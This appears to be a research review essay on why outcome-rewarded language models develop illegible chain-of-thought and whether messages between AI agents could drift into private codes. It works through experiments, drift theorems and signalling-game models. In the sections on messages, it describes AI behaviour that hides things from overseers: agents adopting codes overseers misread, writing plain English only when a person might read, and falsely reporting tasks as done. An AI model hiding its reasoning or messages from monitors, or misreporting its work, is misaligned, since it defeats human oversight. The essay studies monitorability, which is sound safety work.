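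### A fairer test

Anthropic ran a better experiment, which gave the model time to get used to the change. It started with 10,000 correct mathematics traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another Claude model paraphrased them, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model on the paraphrases. If the original wording had carried hidden information, the paraphrases should have lost it, and the new model should have done worse than one fine-tuned on the originals. The two scored almost the same. Models that learned from empty traces, or learned to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the benefit came from the content of the reasoning and not just from the extra time.

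Those traces were readable to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about gibberish. Commenters on Jose's post proposed adapting it by deleting the nonsense words from illegible traces, or replacing them with dots, and fine-tuning a model on what remains. One of them was 90% confident that accuracy would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a bigger fall for traces as strange as o3's, partly because it is hard to tell which words are nonsense. When Jose asked a Claude model to explain one such passage, it only reported being confused. Jose had planned to try paraphrasing and retraining but never did.

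The small models in the SPAR experiments seemed to have learned to ignore the odd tokens they wrote. One model, trained at a high temperature on about 64,000 problems, still wrote some nonsense at a normal temperature. It mostly used the nonsense as filler, as in "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees". When the researchers asked a model about the odd strings it had just written, it restated the solution instead of explaining them.

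The same researchers tried to produce useful shorthand by rewarding the larger of their two models for staying close to a token budget. On problems with a budget of 10 tokens, it cut its reasoning to about 270 tokens and got 86.5% right, compared with 88.8% on problems with a budget of 500. The shorter text was still ordinary reasoning. In a longer run with a budget of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped working the problems out and padded its guesses to the right length. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports no good example of compressed reasoning that was illegible and still worked. The models were small and the training runs were short. One reader replied that a model that keeps producing gibberish should eventually start making some use of it, because it is there.

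The best candidates so far for shorthand that a joint reward might favour are clipped sentences and words such as o3's "watchers", which refers to something the model often needed to mention. Both are less extreme than gibberish.

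## Why would rewarding only the outcome change a model's language?

A model rewarded only for right answers can write strangely before it answers, but something must still cause its wording to drift from the human usage it starts with. Whether agents' messages to each other will also change depends partly on that cause.

People have proposed four main causes. One is that the wording drifts because nothing constrains it. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) compares this to people isolated on an island for four centuries, whose language would change without becoming any better suited to the island. Another is that odd words are leftovers that happened to be present when the model succeeded, so training kept them. A model might also compress its reasoning because long traces reduce its reward. Or it might pick up new language while learning to solve a new kind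 of problem.

These causes can combine. An odd word could start as a leftover and become useful later. But they lead to different predictions:

| Cause | If someone removes the odd text | If long traces cost reward | Where odd text should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | putting it into plain words costs nothing | little change | anywhere, and more of it after longer training |
| Leftovers | deleting it costs little or nothing | less odd text | next to reasoning that tends to succeed |
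| Compression | deleting it hurts, and plain words take more space | more odd text | wherever space is short |
| New language with new problem-solving | unclear, since the language may be only a side effect | unclear | on tasks the original model couldn't do |

1a3orn also doubts that models write strangely to hide their reasoning from people. If they did, they should use words like "marinade" more on alignment tests than on science questions, but o3 did the opposite. The discussion around *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* adds that OpenAI found o3 easier to monitor than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Sonnet's traces are much cleaner.

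### Wording that wanders

If drift were the whole explanation, the strange wording would work no better than plain wording, and rewarding plain language would not hurt performance. DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language made it perform slightly worse. 1a3orn takes this kind of drop as a sign that drift is not a complete explanation. But the reward measured only the share of words in the target language, so it would also have discouraged a foreign word that a bilingual mathematician might use in rough working.

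*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model that supports drift instead. With a reward for accuracy alone, the model stopped keeping to the intended language altogether. A second reward for staying in that language fixed the problem with no loss of accuracy. The paper also warns that this kind of training tends to pull reasoning back towards a model's dominant language. That pull is towards the text the model knows best rather than in a random direction, and in a model trained mostly on English it would make the traces more English.

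### Leftovers from past success

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of what a model writes before answering persists even though it has little or no function. Training strengthens text that accompanies reward, whether or not the text helped earn it.

Suppose a model writes "lantern" while multiplying 17 by 6. If the word appeared at random, training would strengthen it in some traces and weaken it in others, and the effects would cancel. But if the model tends to write it just after splitting 17 into 10 and 7, the step that matters for getting the right answer, "lantern" will appear mostly in traces that succeed, and training will strengthen it along with the step.

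In the post's main example, a model learns from reward to follow a hidden rule for loan applications, such as approving only Canadians. After training, the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it reasoned first. When it had to answer at once, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% if the prompt also stopped asking for reasoning. The post concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. However, guessing could score around 50%, so the reasoning may have contributed a fair amount to the model's accuracy.

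A comparison between hidden rules is better evidence. One rule approved applicants with a positive net income, and another approved those with a negative one. An untrained model that mentions net income will usually treat a high figure as good, which gives the right decision under the first rule and the wrong one under the second. Training made the model mention the relevant fact more often under rules where mentioning it had initially gone with right answers, and less often where it had gone with wrong ones. The model's wording depended on what had accompanied reward, even when it could apply the rule without writing it down.

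The loan traces were in readable English, so they show how useless text survives but not how gibberish does. In a comment under 1a3orn's post, Schoen quotes a remark about gibberish from Meta's report on its Code World Model, a programming model. According to the report, gibberish usually earns less reward and becomes rarer early in training, but it can become more common later, when a few gibberish attempts succeed and training reinforces them. Meta saw this especially in software tasks that the model carries out as an agent.

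A length penalty should remove useless leftover tokens, because each one would lower the reward. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* accepts this, but warns that the penalty would also encourage a model to pack hidden reasoning into fewer tokens.

Text can also help a model without meaning anything, since a transformer does some computation at every token. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition mathematics problems without any reasoning. It got 45% right, and 51% when text such as "Filler: 1 2 3" came before the answer. Jose suspects that odd tokens help in roughly this way, though Jose's own tests of whether models use their illegible text were inconclusive. 1a3orn suggests that a long run of filler can also help by moving a stale line of thought further back in the text, which makes it easier for the model to try something else. In either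 case, deleting the filler would make the model perform somewhat worse, even though the filler has no meaning to translate.

### Private notes, or drift with no function?

Much of the argument over compression has taken place on the forum LessWrong. Some people there think strange traces resemble the notes a person makes while working something out. On this view, the model has seen a lot of human shorthand and copies it rather than inventing its own.

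Their best evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model that DeepSeek trained with a penalty on length and a reward for keeping to one language. Given puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model starts in nearly complete sentences. Later in the trace it drops verbs, leaves out the spaces in lists and shortens the animals' names. These changes save almost nothing, even though they look like compression. The abbreviation "Dg" takes two tokens, for example, while "Dog" takes one. One passage full of abbreviations took 92 tokens, but only 89 with the words written out in full. People abbreviate to save keystrokes, and a model that imitates them will abbreviate whether or not it saves tokens.

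The occasional Chinese in these open models' traces contains a similar clue. One trace has 也不知到, which must be a mistake for 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters of the two phrases sound the same, so a person typing Chinese by sound could pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't type by sound, so it presumably learned the mistake from text that people typed.

Others reply that no human notes look like o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and that using the same word twice in a row isn't efficient. They think o3's writing drifted away from human language because nothing rewarded it for sounding human. The first group answers that good training should remove such text if it is worse than English, and that o3 probably shows the faults of one company's training.

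Schoen's position combines elements of both. He compares o3's traces to phone notes that changed over time until probably nobody else could read them. So notes can drift too, and "private notes" can mean either borrowed shorthand or words whose meanings have changed. Someone who knows the subject can usually follow the shorthand, but words like o3's "aggregator" are harder because the reader has to know how the writer's usage developed. It is also not clear that o3's new vocabulary saved space. OpenAI found that on the test with the falsified log, o3 talked about oversight steadily more during capabilities training, while its traces stayed about the same length.

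The two sides also disagree about whether outcome reward shifts the meanings of words by default. Schoen holds that it will unless developers prevent it. Sceptics point out that traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Kimi and many other models read much more like ordinary English than o3's, and that some of these models are more capable than o3. Schoen answers that their developers may have trained the traces to be readable, which outsiders can't check. But if strange traces count as evidence for Schoen's claim and readable ones are attributed to developers' intervention, no trace could count against it. R1-Zero is therefore the most useful case, because DeepSeek has described its training. That training included none of the countermeasures Schoen suspects elsewhere, and the resulting traces, though hard to read, were apparently much less strange than o3's.

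A newer example comes from Anthropic, whose models had the best reputation for legible reasoning. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser and heavier in jargon than that of earlier models. The card also reports illegible reasoning in a few training environments where the model worked for a long time. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* reproduces the sample, in which the model seems to be playing a card game like FreeCell. Hyphens join nearly all the words, and skull emojis accumulate where a plan fails. A patient reader can still work out parts of it. "K♣→t2" probably means moving the king of clubs to the second column, and "8♥→CELL-✗-FULL" that the eight of hearts can't go into a spare cell because the cells are full.

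Belshaw is inclined to call this compression rather than a language. The notation for moves is shorter than sentences would be, but the skulls and a drawn-out "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH" save no space. According to the card, the model typically returns to more normal writing shortly before it uses a tool or answers a person.

Models can read text that is too compressed for people. Sullivan and Koller cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who used prompts alone to condense text this far, with little loss to the models reading it. But there is no clear case in which a reward for results produced such text.

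### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller, researchers at Saarland University, hypothesize the fourth cause, that new language comes with new ways of solving problems. Before testing this, they prove three theorems about what training allows.

They begin by turning drift into a quantity. Let $P_{\mathrm{HL}}$ stand for human language: for each question $x$, it gives the probability that people would write a particular trace $z$ and answer $y$. A model $\pi$ has its own probabilities for the same texts. The model's language drift is

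$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

This is the same KL divergence as in the reference penalty, except that it compares the model with human language and averages over what people write instead of what the model writes. Drift is therefore large when people often write things that the model almost never would. Nobody can calculate $P_{\mathrm{HL}}$, but the proofs only require it to exist. They also assume that every possible text has a nonzero probability.

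Sullivan and Koller then describe training very loosely. A reinforcement learning run is any sequence of models whose expected reward $R$, the chance of giving the right answer, never falls. A fine-tuning run is any sequence whose fit to the example texts never gets worse. The theorems are:

1. Reinforcement learning puts no ceiling on drift: $\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n^{\mathrm{RL}}) = \infty$, where the supremum runs over all possible runs from a given starting model.
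2. Fine-tuning does put a ceiling on it: there is a finite $\gamma$ with $\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n^{\mathrm{SFT}}) \le \gamma$.
3. Any limit on drift also limits reward. For every limit $\varepsilon \ge 0$ there is a looser limit $\delta > \varepsilon$ such that

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi) \le \delta} R(\pi) > \max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi) \le \varepsilon} R(\pi)$$

To prove the first, Sullivan and Koller imagine a model that always writes the trace people are least likely to write and then gives the best answer. They blend this model into the starting model in ever larger proportions. Reward never drops below its starting level, because the imagined model's answers are as good as possible, while the probability of everything people normally write shrinks towards zero. Drift therefore grows without limit. This can't happen in fine-tuning, because a model that gave almost no probability to the example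 texts would fit them badly.

The third proof uses a model that always gives the best answer. People sometimes give answers that this model never gives, so its drift is infinite. The proof then takes the best model within some limit on drift and blends in a little of the perfect one. The blend earns more reward, so it must exceed the limit, since otherwise the model before blending wouldn't have been the best within it.

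### What the theorems leave open

The first theorem shows that a model could drift into gibberish without losing reward, but not that any real training method would cause this. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this limit and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. Their description of a training run includes no learning algorithm and no penalty for moving away from a reference model.

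The measure is also a poor guide to legibility. Suppose people explain something in three equally common and equally clear ways. A model that gives the first explanation 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has a drift of about 1.98. A model that writes gibberish half the time and otherwise gives all three equally often has a drift of only 0.69. If the first model stopped using the other two explanations, its drift would be infinite, even though it would still write only clear English. The proof of the first theorem would also hold if the model always wrote the clearest possible trace.

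The ceiling in the second theorem is finite, but it depends on the largest ratio between how likely a text is in human language and how likely it is in the training examples, and that ratio can be enormous for long texts. Examples full of strange language would also teach the model strange language. So the theorem doesn't conflict with Schoen's suspicion that fine-tuning produced much of o3's repetition. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular fine-tuning run can drift further than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

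They draw their most worrying conclusion from the third theorem, that developers may have to give up some performance or some ability to read traces. But they concede that the extra drift can occur entirely in the answers, with no change in the reasoning. Suppose that when people are asked for 17 × 6, 99% answer 102 and 1% answer 112. A model that copies people's correct working but answers 112 once in a million tries has a drift of about 0.08. Removing that error makes the drift infinite. Perfect accuracy therefore requires unlimited drift, as the theorem says, but here a model can get within a millionth of perfect accuracy using only reasoning that people already write.

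Sullivan and Koller reply with the example of a task that people mostly fail. A model that kept writing typical human reasoning but followed it with right answers would change what that reasoning means, which they count as drift. The model could instead write the correct reasoning that people rarely produce. If people solve a problem 1% of the time and a model solves it 99% of the time by writing out their rare correct solutions, its drift is about 4.5, far above that of the model that wrote gibberish half the time. A mathematician could still read all of its reasoning, so the theorem doesn't show that keeping reasoning readable lowers reward.

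### Thirty small training runs

Sullivan and Koller's experiment tests the fourth cause more directly. They reasoned that if a model can already do a task, training only has to make its existing behaviour more reliable, so its language should not change. A task that is new to the model requires new behaviour, which may involve new language.

They used three small models that had learned only to predict text: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The task was GSM8K, a set of school word problems with worked solutions. These problems are hard enough for such weak models that GSM8K can stand in for a frontier task. After searching for good settings, they trained each model with reinforcement learning and, separately, with fine-tuning. They repeated each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

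After answering the question, the untrained models invented more questions and answered those until they ran out of space. Only the last answer counted for reward, so Sullivan and Koller checked the first answer as well. The two columns for untrained models below don't overlap, so adding them gives a rough measure of what each model could already do.

| Model | Untrained, first answer correct | Untrained, last answer correct | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
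|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen could solve about 61% of the problems, and roughly two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after the first answer. Llama and Gemma could solve very few, so they had to learn something new.

To measure legibility, the researchers cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of the way through. Three other small models, of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, read each partial trace without seeing the question and guessed the final answer of the model that wrote it. A guess counted as correct if it matched the writer's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In another version, the readers were copies of the writer's base model from the other four runs of the same kind of training.

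The next table gives the area under the curve of the difference between the two kinds of training. A negative number means that traces from reinforcement learning were harder to read than those from fine-tuning. Because one method was usually more accurate, the researchers also compared saved versions of the models with similar accuracy.

| Readers | Versions compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
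| Three outside models | best | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Three outside models | equal accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Other runs of the same model | best | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Other runs of the same model | equal accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The results for outside readers fit the hypothesis. Reinforcement learning made traces harder to follow in the two models that had to learn the task, but made almost no difference in the one that mostly knew it. When the researchers swapped in a trace of similar length from another question, every model became less likely to give its original answer, so the traces as a whole contributed to the answers.

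But the drift was mild. In one problem, a groomer charges 100 dollars and gives a 30% discount. In Llama's trace after reinforcement learning, the 100 dollars is described as "the cost of the dog" before the correct conclusion that the grooming costs 70 dollars. Sullivan and Koller present this as a shift in what a phrase refers to, though it could as easily be a small model's mistake. The trace is still easy to read, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that nothing in these runs is as illegible as some traces from frontier models.

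The readers may also have been responding to style. Fine-tuned models imitate GSM8K's worked solutions, and small models trained on a lot of mathematics have probably seen many solutions like them. Traces that leave out numbers from the question would also score badly, even if anyone with the question could follow them. The evidence that new tasks cause drift comes from three models on one dataset. Only Qwen counts as already knowing the task, and it differs from the other two in many other ways. Gemma, which did worst at the start, drifted less than Llama, and Sullivan and Koller say this is because it succeeded too rarely to learn much. That is plausible, but the hypothesis then allows for little drift on very hard tasks as well as on easy ones. Sullivan and Koller plan to add more datasets and a test of the third theorem.

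Llama models whose training runs differed only in random seed were worse at reading each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, and so were Gemma models. Qwen models were better at it. Sullivan and Koller infer that when drift occurs, each run drifts in its own direction, so even a monitor trained on the same data might not understand another model's reasoning. The fine-tuned models had all learned to imitate the same solutions, which would help them understand one another and explains some of the gap. The SPAR runs are evidence against separate drift, because the same odd tokens appeared under different seeds. If runs do drift apart, though, agents trained separately on the same tasks could become worse at reading each other. Agents trained together might avoid this by changing together.

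## How does a message to another agent differ from private reasoning?

A model writes each token of its reasoning trace by reading the text so far, using the same weights that produced that text. Training that changes those weights therefore changes how the model writes and how it reads at once. If o3 comes to write "the aggregator" for whatever scores it, o3 also has to interpret that term a few lines later.

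A message can have readers other than its sender, such as an agent trained alongside the sender, a fixed agent that doesn't change, an agent somebody else trained, or a person. The reader determines how much the sender's wording can change before the team starts to lose reward, and a small game shows how much that is.

### Four situations and four words

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969 to explain how words could get their meanings without anyone agreeing on them first. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes such a game, in which a sender knows the state of the world but can act only by sending a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, which decides the payoff for both.

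Suppose one agent, the inspector, checks a pump and another, the mechanic, repairs it. The pump is leaking, hot, jammed or fine, each a quarter of the time, and the inspector can send one word: "leak", "heat", "jam" or "fine". The mechanic then picks one of four jobs, only one of which suits the pump's condition. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the mechanic picks the right job and 0 otherwise.

A perfect code leads to the right job every time. The inspector must use a different word for each condition, which it can do in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and the mechanic can read each of these correctly in only one way. One of these 24 codes gives the words their ordinary English meanings. Another uses "heat" for a leak and "leak" for a hot pump, and earns the same reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives driving on the right as an example of the same thing, since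 driving on the left would work as well if everyone did it.

If the agents start with English and only the inspector swaps "leak" and "heat", the mechanic cools the leaking pumps and seals the hot ones, so the pair succeeds only 50% of the time. If the mechanic swaps the words too, the success rate returns to 100%. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, gives the general rule that a code in games of this kind is perfect exactly when either player would do worse by changing its own part alone.

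One might expect agents that learn together to avoid the loss by changing together. But training usually shifts probabilities a little at a time. Say that each agent, independently, follows the swapped code with probability $p$ and English otherwise. The swap doesn't affect half of the messages, and on the other half the agents succeed only when both follow the same code. Their success rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-p)^2 + p^2\right] = 1 - p + p^2$$

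This falls from 100% at $p = 0$ to 75% at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, then rises again. Until the halfway point, every small step towards the swapped code lowers the reward, so training pushes the agents back to English. Co-training therefore makes a private code workable once the agents have it, but doesn't by itself move them away from English.

Given enough time, random changes can still move agents from one code to another. *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (Fox, Touri and Shamma, 2013) models a population whose members mostly imitate the most successful agents and occasionally try something at random. When the random changes are rare enough, efficient languages come to dominate, but the language keeps drifting.

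Agents built on language models can also change what their words mean more quickly, by discussing the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Bertrand Russell's joke that speechless elders could hardly have met in parliament and agreed to call a cow a cow. Agents that already share English could make such an agreement. The inspector can write "from now on, 'heat' means a leak", and both agents can switch at once without losing anything. But the agreement would be in English, so an overseer might find it.

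### Spare words

Real languages have far more words than they need. If we add a fifth word, "drip", which the mechanic also takes to mean a leak, the inspector can write "leak", "drip" or any mixture of the two and still succeed every time. Its choice between them can therefore drift.

Whether one synonym eventually replaces the other depends on how the agents learn. Lipowska and Lipowski (2022), in *Stability and evolution of synonyms and homonyms in signaling game*, simulated 1,000 agents that started with two equally good words for each of ten objects. After each success, the speaker and the hearer added 1 to the weight they gave the word. When agents chose words in proportion to their weights, both synonyms were still in use after a million time steps. When agents first raised the weights to the power of 1.5, which made a word with a small lead disproportionately popular, one synonym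 had almost entirely replaced the other after 50,000 steps.

Language models don't keep weights of this kind, so neither result applies to them directly. The method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero wouldn't change the probabilities of two synonyms that always lead to success, because attempts with equal rewards all have an advantage of zero. The probabilities would change only when some attempts failed for another reason, as happened with "lantern" in the multiplication example.

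A spare word also opens a path from English to the swapped code on which the agents never fail. It works like exchanging the contents of two cups with the help of a third:

1. The inspector settles on "drip" for a leak, so "leak" falls out of use.
2. The mechanic comes to read "leak" as meaning a hot pump. This costs nothing, because nobody is sending the word.
3. The inspector starts to write "leak" for a hot pump, and "heat" falls out of use.
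4. The mechanic comes to read "heat" as meaning a leak.
5. The inspector starts to write "heat" for a leak.

English is therefore less secure than the four-word game suggests. But none of these steps increases the agents' reward, so the agents would follow them only by chance, and a reference penalty would pull against them. A mechanic that never changes stops the process at step 2, because it still reads "leak" as a leak.

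In the simplest case that Lipowska and Lipowski tried, the agents began with one word for two objects, and about half of their messages failed. The agents replaced it with two separate words, quickly under some learning rules and slowly under others. A word whose meaning shifts, like o3's "marinade", would cause similar failures in a message if what the receiver did next depended on it.

### When words cost something

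Developers sometimes penalize length, which changes which codes are best. If the team loses one percentage point for every word, agents that use four-word reports such as "The pump is leaking" score 96. If they cut each report to one English word, they score 99, and any mechanic that knows English can still understand them. The swapped code also scores 99. So the penalty favors shorter messages, but it doesn't favor one short code over another.

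Sometimes the shortest message isn't English. Suppose the inspector often has to write "shut the valve, drain the tank and replace the seal", which is ten words. If the agents use "K7" instead, they save nine points each time. A co-trained mechanic could learn what "K7" means from the rewards alone. A fixed mechanic would need a definition, which the inspector can give by adding "call this K7" to the first message. This loses three points once and saves nine on every later use. Someone who reads the whole exchange will find that definition, but there may not be one if the agents learned "K7" in training.

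The saving from an abbreviation also has to outweigh any confusion it causes, which isn't a problem for a model writing for itself. If mechanics who don't know "K7" always get the job wrong, the abbreviation is worth using only when they make up less than 9% of the mechanics the inspector deals with.

*When LLMs Develop Languages* describes a method that deliberately favors brevity. Several language-model agents create compact symbol systems for reasoning, and the method keeps the systems that produce correct answers with fewer tokens, whether or not people can read them.

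A per-word penalty also discourages agents from including information that only an overseer needs. If the inspector adds "pressure normal" to each report for a safety log, and the mechanic's job never depends on it, adding those two words loses two points and gains none. Information about rare events can be lost too. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms describes a case where one of two states comes up 90% of the time. A receiver that ignores all signals and always acts for the common state is right 90% of the time, and a population can get stuck with that strategy. Skyrms adds that high stakes can make up for rarity, as they do with predators, but for trained agents the stakes have to be part of the reward.

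### What to expect from each kind of receiver

These calculations lead to different predictions for different receivers:

| Receiver | Will words change their meanings? | How far will messages shrink if words cost reward? |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the sender (self-play) | They can, by chance or through spare words | Past the point where outsiders can follow |
| A fixed agent | No, because the sender loses reward | To the shortest text the receiver already understands, or to terms the sender has defined |
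| An agent from a separate training run | They may, in a different direction in each run | Each run may have abbreviations that fail outside it |
| A mixed population | Not while most receivers read ordinary English | To codes that nearly every receiver knows |

Self-play is the condition most like a reasoning trace, because the same weights write and read the messages. Skyrms shows that newcomers with a better code can fail in a large population because they mostly meet agents that don't share it. In one example, the population ignores signals, and two states come up 20% and 80% of the time. Skyrms measures how often agents meet their own type on a scale from 0 (meetings are random) to 1 (agents meet only their own type). Agents that use signals can invade this population once the value reaches about 0.45. In self-play the value is 1, so a better code never has to survive among agents that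 don't know it.

The comparison is imperfect because each type of agent in Skyrms's model has a fixed pair of rules, one for sending and one for receiving. Shared weights don't guarantee such a pairing. A model could learn to write "heat" for a leak before it learned to read the word that way, and the team would lose reward in the meantime.

Agents from separate runs might have no chance to correct a mismatch, because if they never met in training, the misunderstandings would begin only when someone connected them. Suppose two teams have each settled on one of the 24 codes at random. If the inspector from one team works with the mechanic from the other, they will succeed a quarter of the time on average, which is no better than guessing. Real agents should do much better because they all start from human language, and the small models that Sullivan and Koller trained in separate runs gave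 mixed evidence on whether such runs diverge at all.

In a mixed population, an inspector's success rate depends on how many mechanics have already switched codes. Suppose a fifth of the mechanics stay with English while the rest learn the swapped code. An inspector using the swapped code always succeeds with the larger group and succeeds half the time with the smaller one, so it succeeds 90% of the time overall. If everyone had stayed with English, the rate would have been 100%. But an inspector that returned to English alone would succeed only 60% of the time, because the larger group would misread half its messages. An inspector that must use a single code for everyone does best with the one most of its receivers know. This favours English while most agents use it, but it would also keep a population in a private code once the majority had switched.

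All of this assumes the inspector can't tell the mechanics apart. An inspector that can tell them apart could write English to some and the swapped code to the others, and succeed every time. Including a few people among the receivers would then keep messages readable only when the sender thinks a person might be reading.

### Messages are outputs

Language models treat their reasoning traces differently from their outputs, which include messages to other agents. The game leaves out this difference.

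OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports tests of 13 reasoning models in 2026. OpenAI took problems from standard benchmarks and added an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. The frontier models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the rule but kept breaking it. They controlled their outputs far better than their reasoning.

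If models have so little control over their traces, they may not easily be able to stop some of the strangeness there, and it need not spread to text they do control. Models with garbled traces mostly still gave readable answers, which fits this idea. A developer can also expect an agent to follow an instruction to write plainly much more reliably in its messages to other agents than in its trace. However, the tests measured whether models followed simple rules about form and wording. They didn't look at whether words had shifted in meaning, or at messages between agents.

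Better control over wording also has a disadvantage for overseers, because it lets an agent deliberately write coded messages if someone asks it to or if it works out that a code would help.

It is also unclear whether outputs would stay so controllable if agents were rewarded only for the team's results. OpenAI found that models' control over their traces declined with further training. In one small open model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, it fell by more than a factor of ten. Today's models learn to write answers that people will read and judge. If training constrained the wording of messages as little as it constrains the wording of traces, agents might lose some control over their messages too.

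Private reasoning may already be becoming more like a message. *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was better at controlling its reasoning trace. OpenAI is still investigating why.

### The missing context

In the pump game, the mechanic can't see the pump. If he could, the pair would succeed whatever the inspector wrote, including "marinade". The reader of a trace is usually in roughly that position, because the question and all the earlier working are still in front of it. A stray word therefore usually does little harm, and only the parts that add something new, such as an intermediate result, have to be right.

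A message has to supply information the receiver lacks, so garbled text that did no harm in a reasoning trace is more likely to lose reward in a message. This holds even in self-play, provided that the two copies of the model have different information. The receiving copy has the same weights as the sender, but without the sender's reasoning it can't fill in what the message leaves out.

Shared context lets agents say less. Huttegger recounts Lewis's example of someone who finds quicksand and warns others by standing a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Huttegger points out that the warning works only for people who already take a scarecrow to stand for a person. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signaling* notes that some readings of an ambiguous remark make sense only to people who share a background.

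Agents that have worked together for hours share context that an overseer lacks. "Same as Tuesday, other valve" is ordinary English, but it means little to anyone who hasn't seen Tuesday's log. Messages can become hard to follow in this way without any training or change in the language. This is also easier to fix than a private code, because an overseer who gets the log can understand the message.

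### Should agents use human language at all?

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, think that training agents to cooperate could pull their messages away from human language in two ways. First, agents may compress their messages. If communication is limited or uses up resources, or if training optimizes it along with the task, agents gain by sending only the distinctions their partners need. Second, sender and receiver adapt to each other, so training shapes a message together with the internal states that produce it and result from it. Success depends on whether the sender's state leads, through the message, to a useful state in the receiver, regardless of what the message would mean to a person. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which agents that began with human language drifted away from it under a task reward.

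The pump game supports the argument about compression, at least when using words carries a penalty. It gives less support to the argument about adaptation, which explains how two agents could keep up with each other's changes but not why they would start to change. *Xeno-Interpretability* is theoretical and includes no training experiment, and the shared concepts beyond human understanding that it warns about are hypothetical.

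Pierucci and colleagues warn that messages could stay grammatical while their effect on the receiver depended on something a human reader can't recover. In the swapped code, for example, every word is English, but an overseer who read "heat" would look for the wrong fault.

Some researchers want agents to give up human language deliberately. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that it suits machines badly. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and writing a message reduces it to a short string of words. Many different states produce the same string, so the receiver can't tell which one the sender was in. The receiver acts on a slightly wrong reconstruction, and the errors build up as it sends messages of its own. Zhou and colleagues suggest building models for structured communication and cooperation from the start.

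Messages lose information, but the loss can be harmless. The inspector's internal state might include the pump's colour, the time of day and a half-finished thought about the next pump. The mechanic needs only one fact out of four, so a one-word message that loses nearly everything still succeeds every time. Zhou and colleagues measure error as the distance between the sender's state and the receiver's reconstruction of it, which counts every lost detail as error. A private code made of words would lose details in the same way, so their argument supports letting agents exchange the numbers directly more than it supports odd wording.

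Some of the failures they cite also have little to do with language. In one study, agents reported finishing a task they hadn't carried out, which they could have done in any language. Replacing natural language also wouldn't have to stop people from understanding the messages. Older agent languages such as KQML defined exactly what each type of message required and what effect it should have, and engineers could look up the definitions.

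Zhou and colleagues accept that human language makes a system easier to read, debug and correct. It also lets strangers cooperate. The 24 codes are equally good for two agents with time to learn one, but strangers need a code that both will expect. Huttegger doubts that players in the bare signalling game could find one, because nothing makes any of the codes stand out. But nearly all language models learned from human writing, so they can use English at the first meeting, whereas they would have to teach each other a private code.

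English is still an imperfect common code. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that even models as closely related as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 interpret some of the same language differently. But a code based on one model's internal states would probably transfer even less well, because another model's states need not be organized in the same way. The advantage of English between unfamiliar agents affects training only if the agents meet unfamiliar agents during it, because a team that trains only with itself gets no reward for staying understandable to outsiders.

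## What happened to language when earlier dialogue agents were trained for reward?

Researchers were training agents to talk to each other for reward several years before today's language models existed. The networks were tiny by current standards, but their exchanges resemble messages between language-model agents more closely than reasoning traces do, because one agent wrote, another had to read and act, and the reward depended on the result.

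### Bargaining bots

In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two agents at Facebook's AI lab negotiate in English over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, totalling 10 points for the whole set, and both got nothing if they reported different deals. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. That made them fluent but too ready to compromise, so the researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning, using the points won as the reward.

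When the researchers updated both agents, the messages diverged from human language, though the paper reports this in one sentence without measurements. For the main experiments, the researchers trained one agent against a fixed copy of the imitation model and made one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. The trained agent's English stayed close to people's. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts human messages, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. The fixed partner and the human dialogues probably both helped, but the paper doesn't separate their effects.

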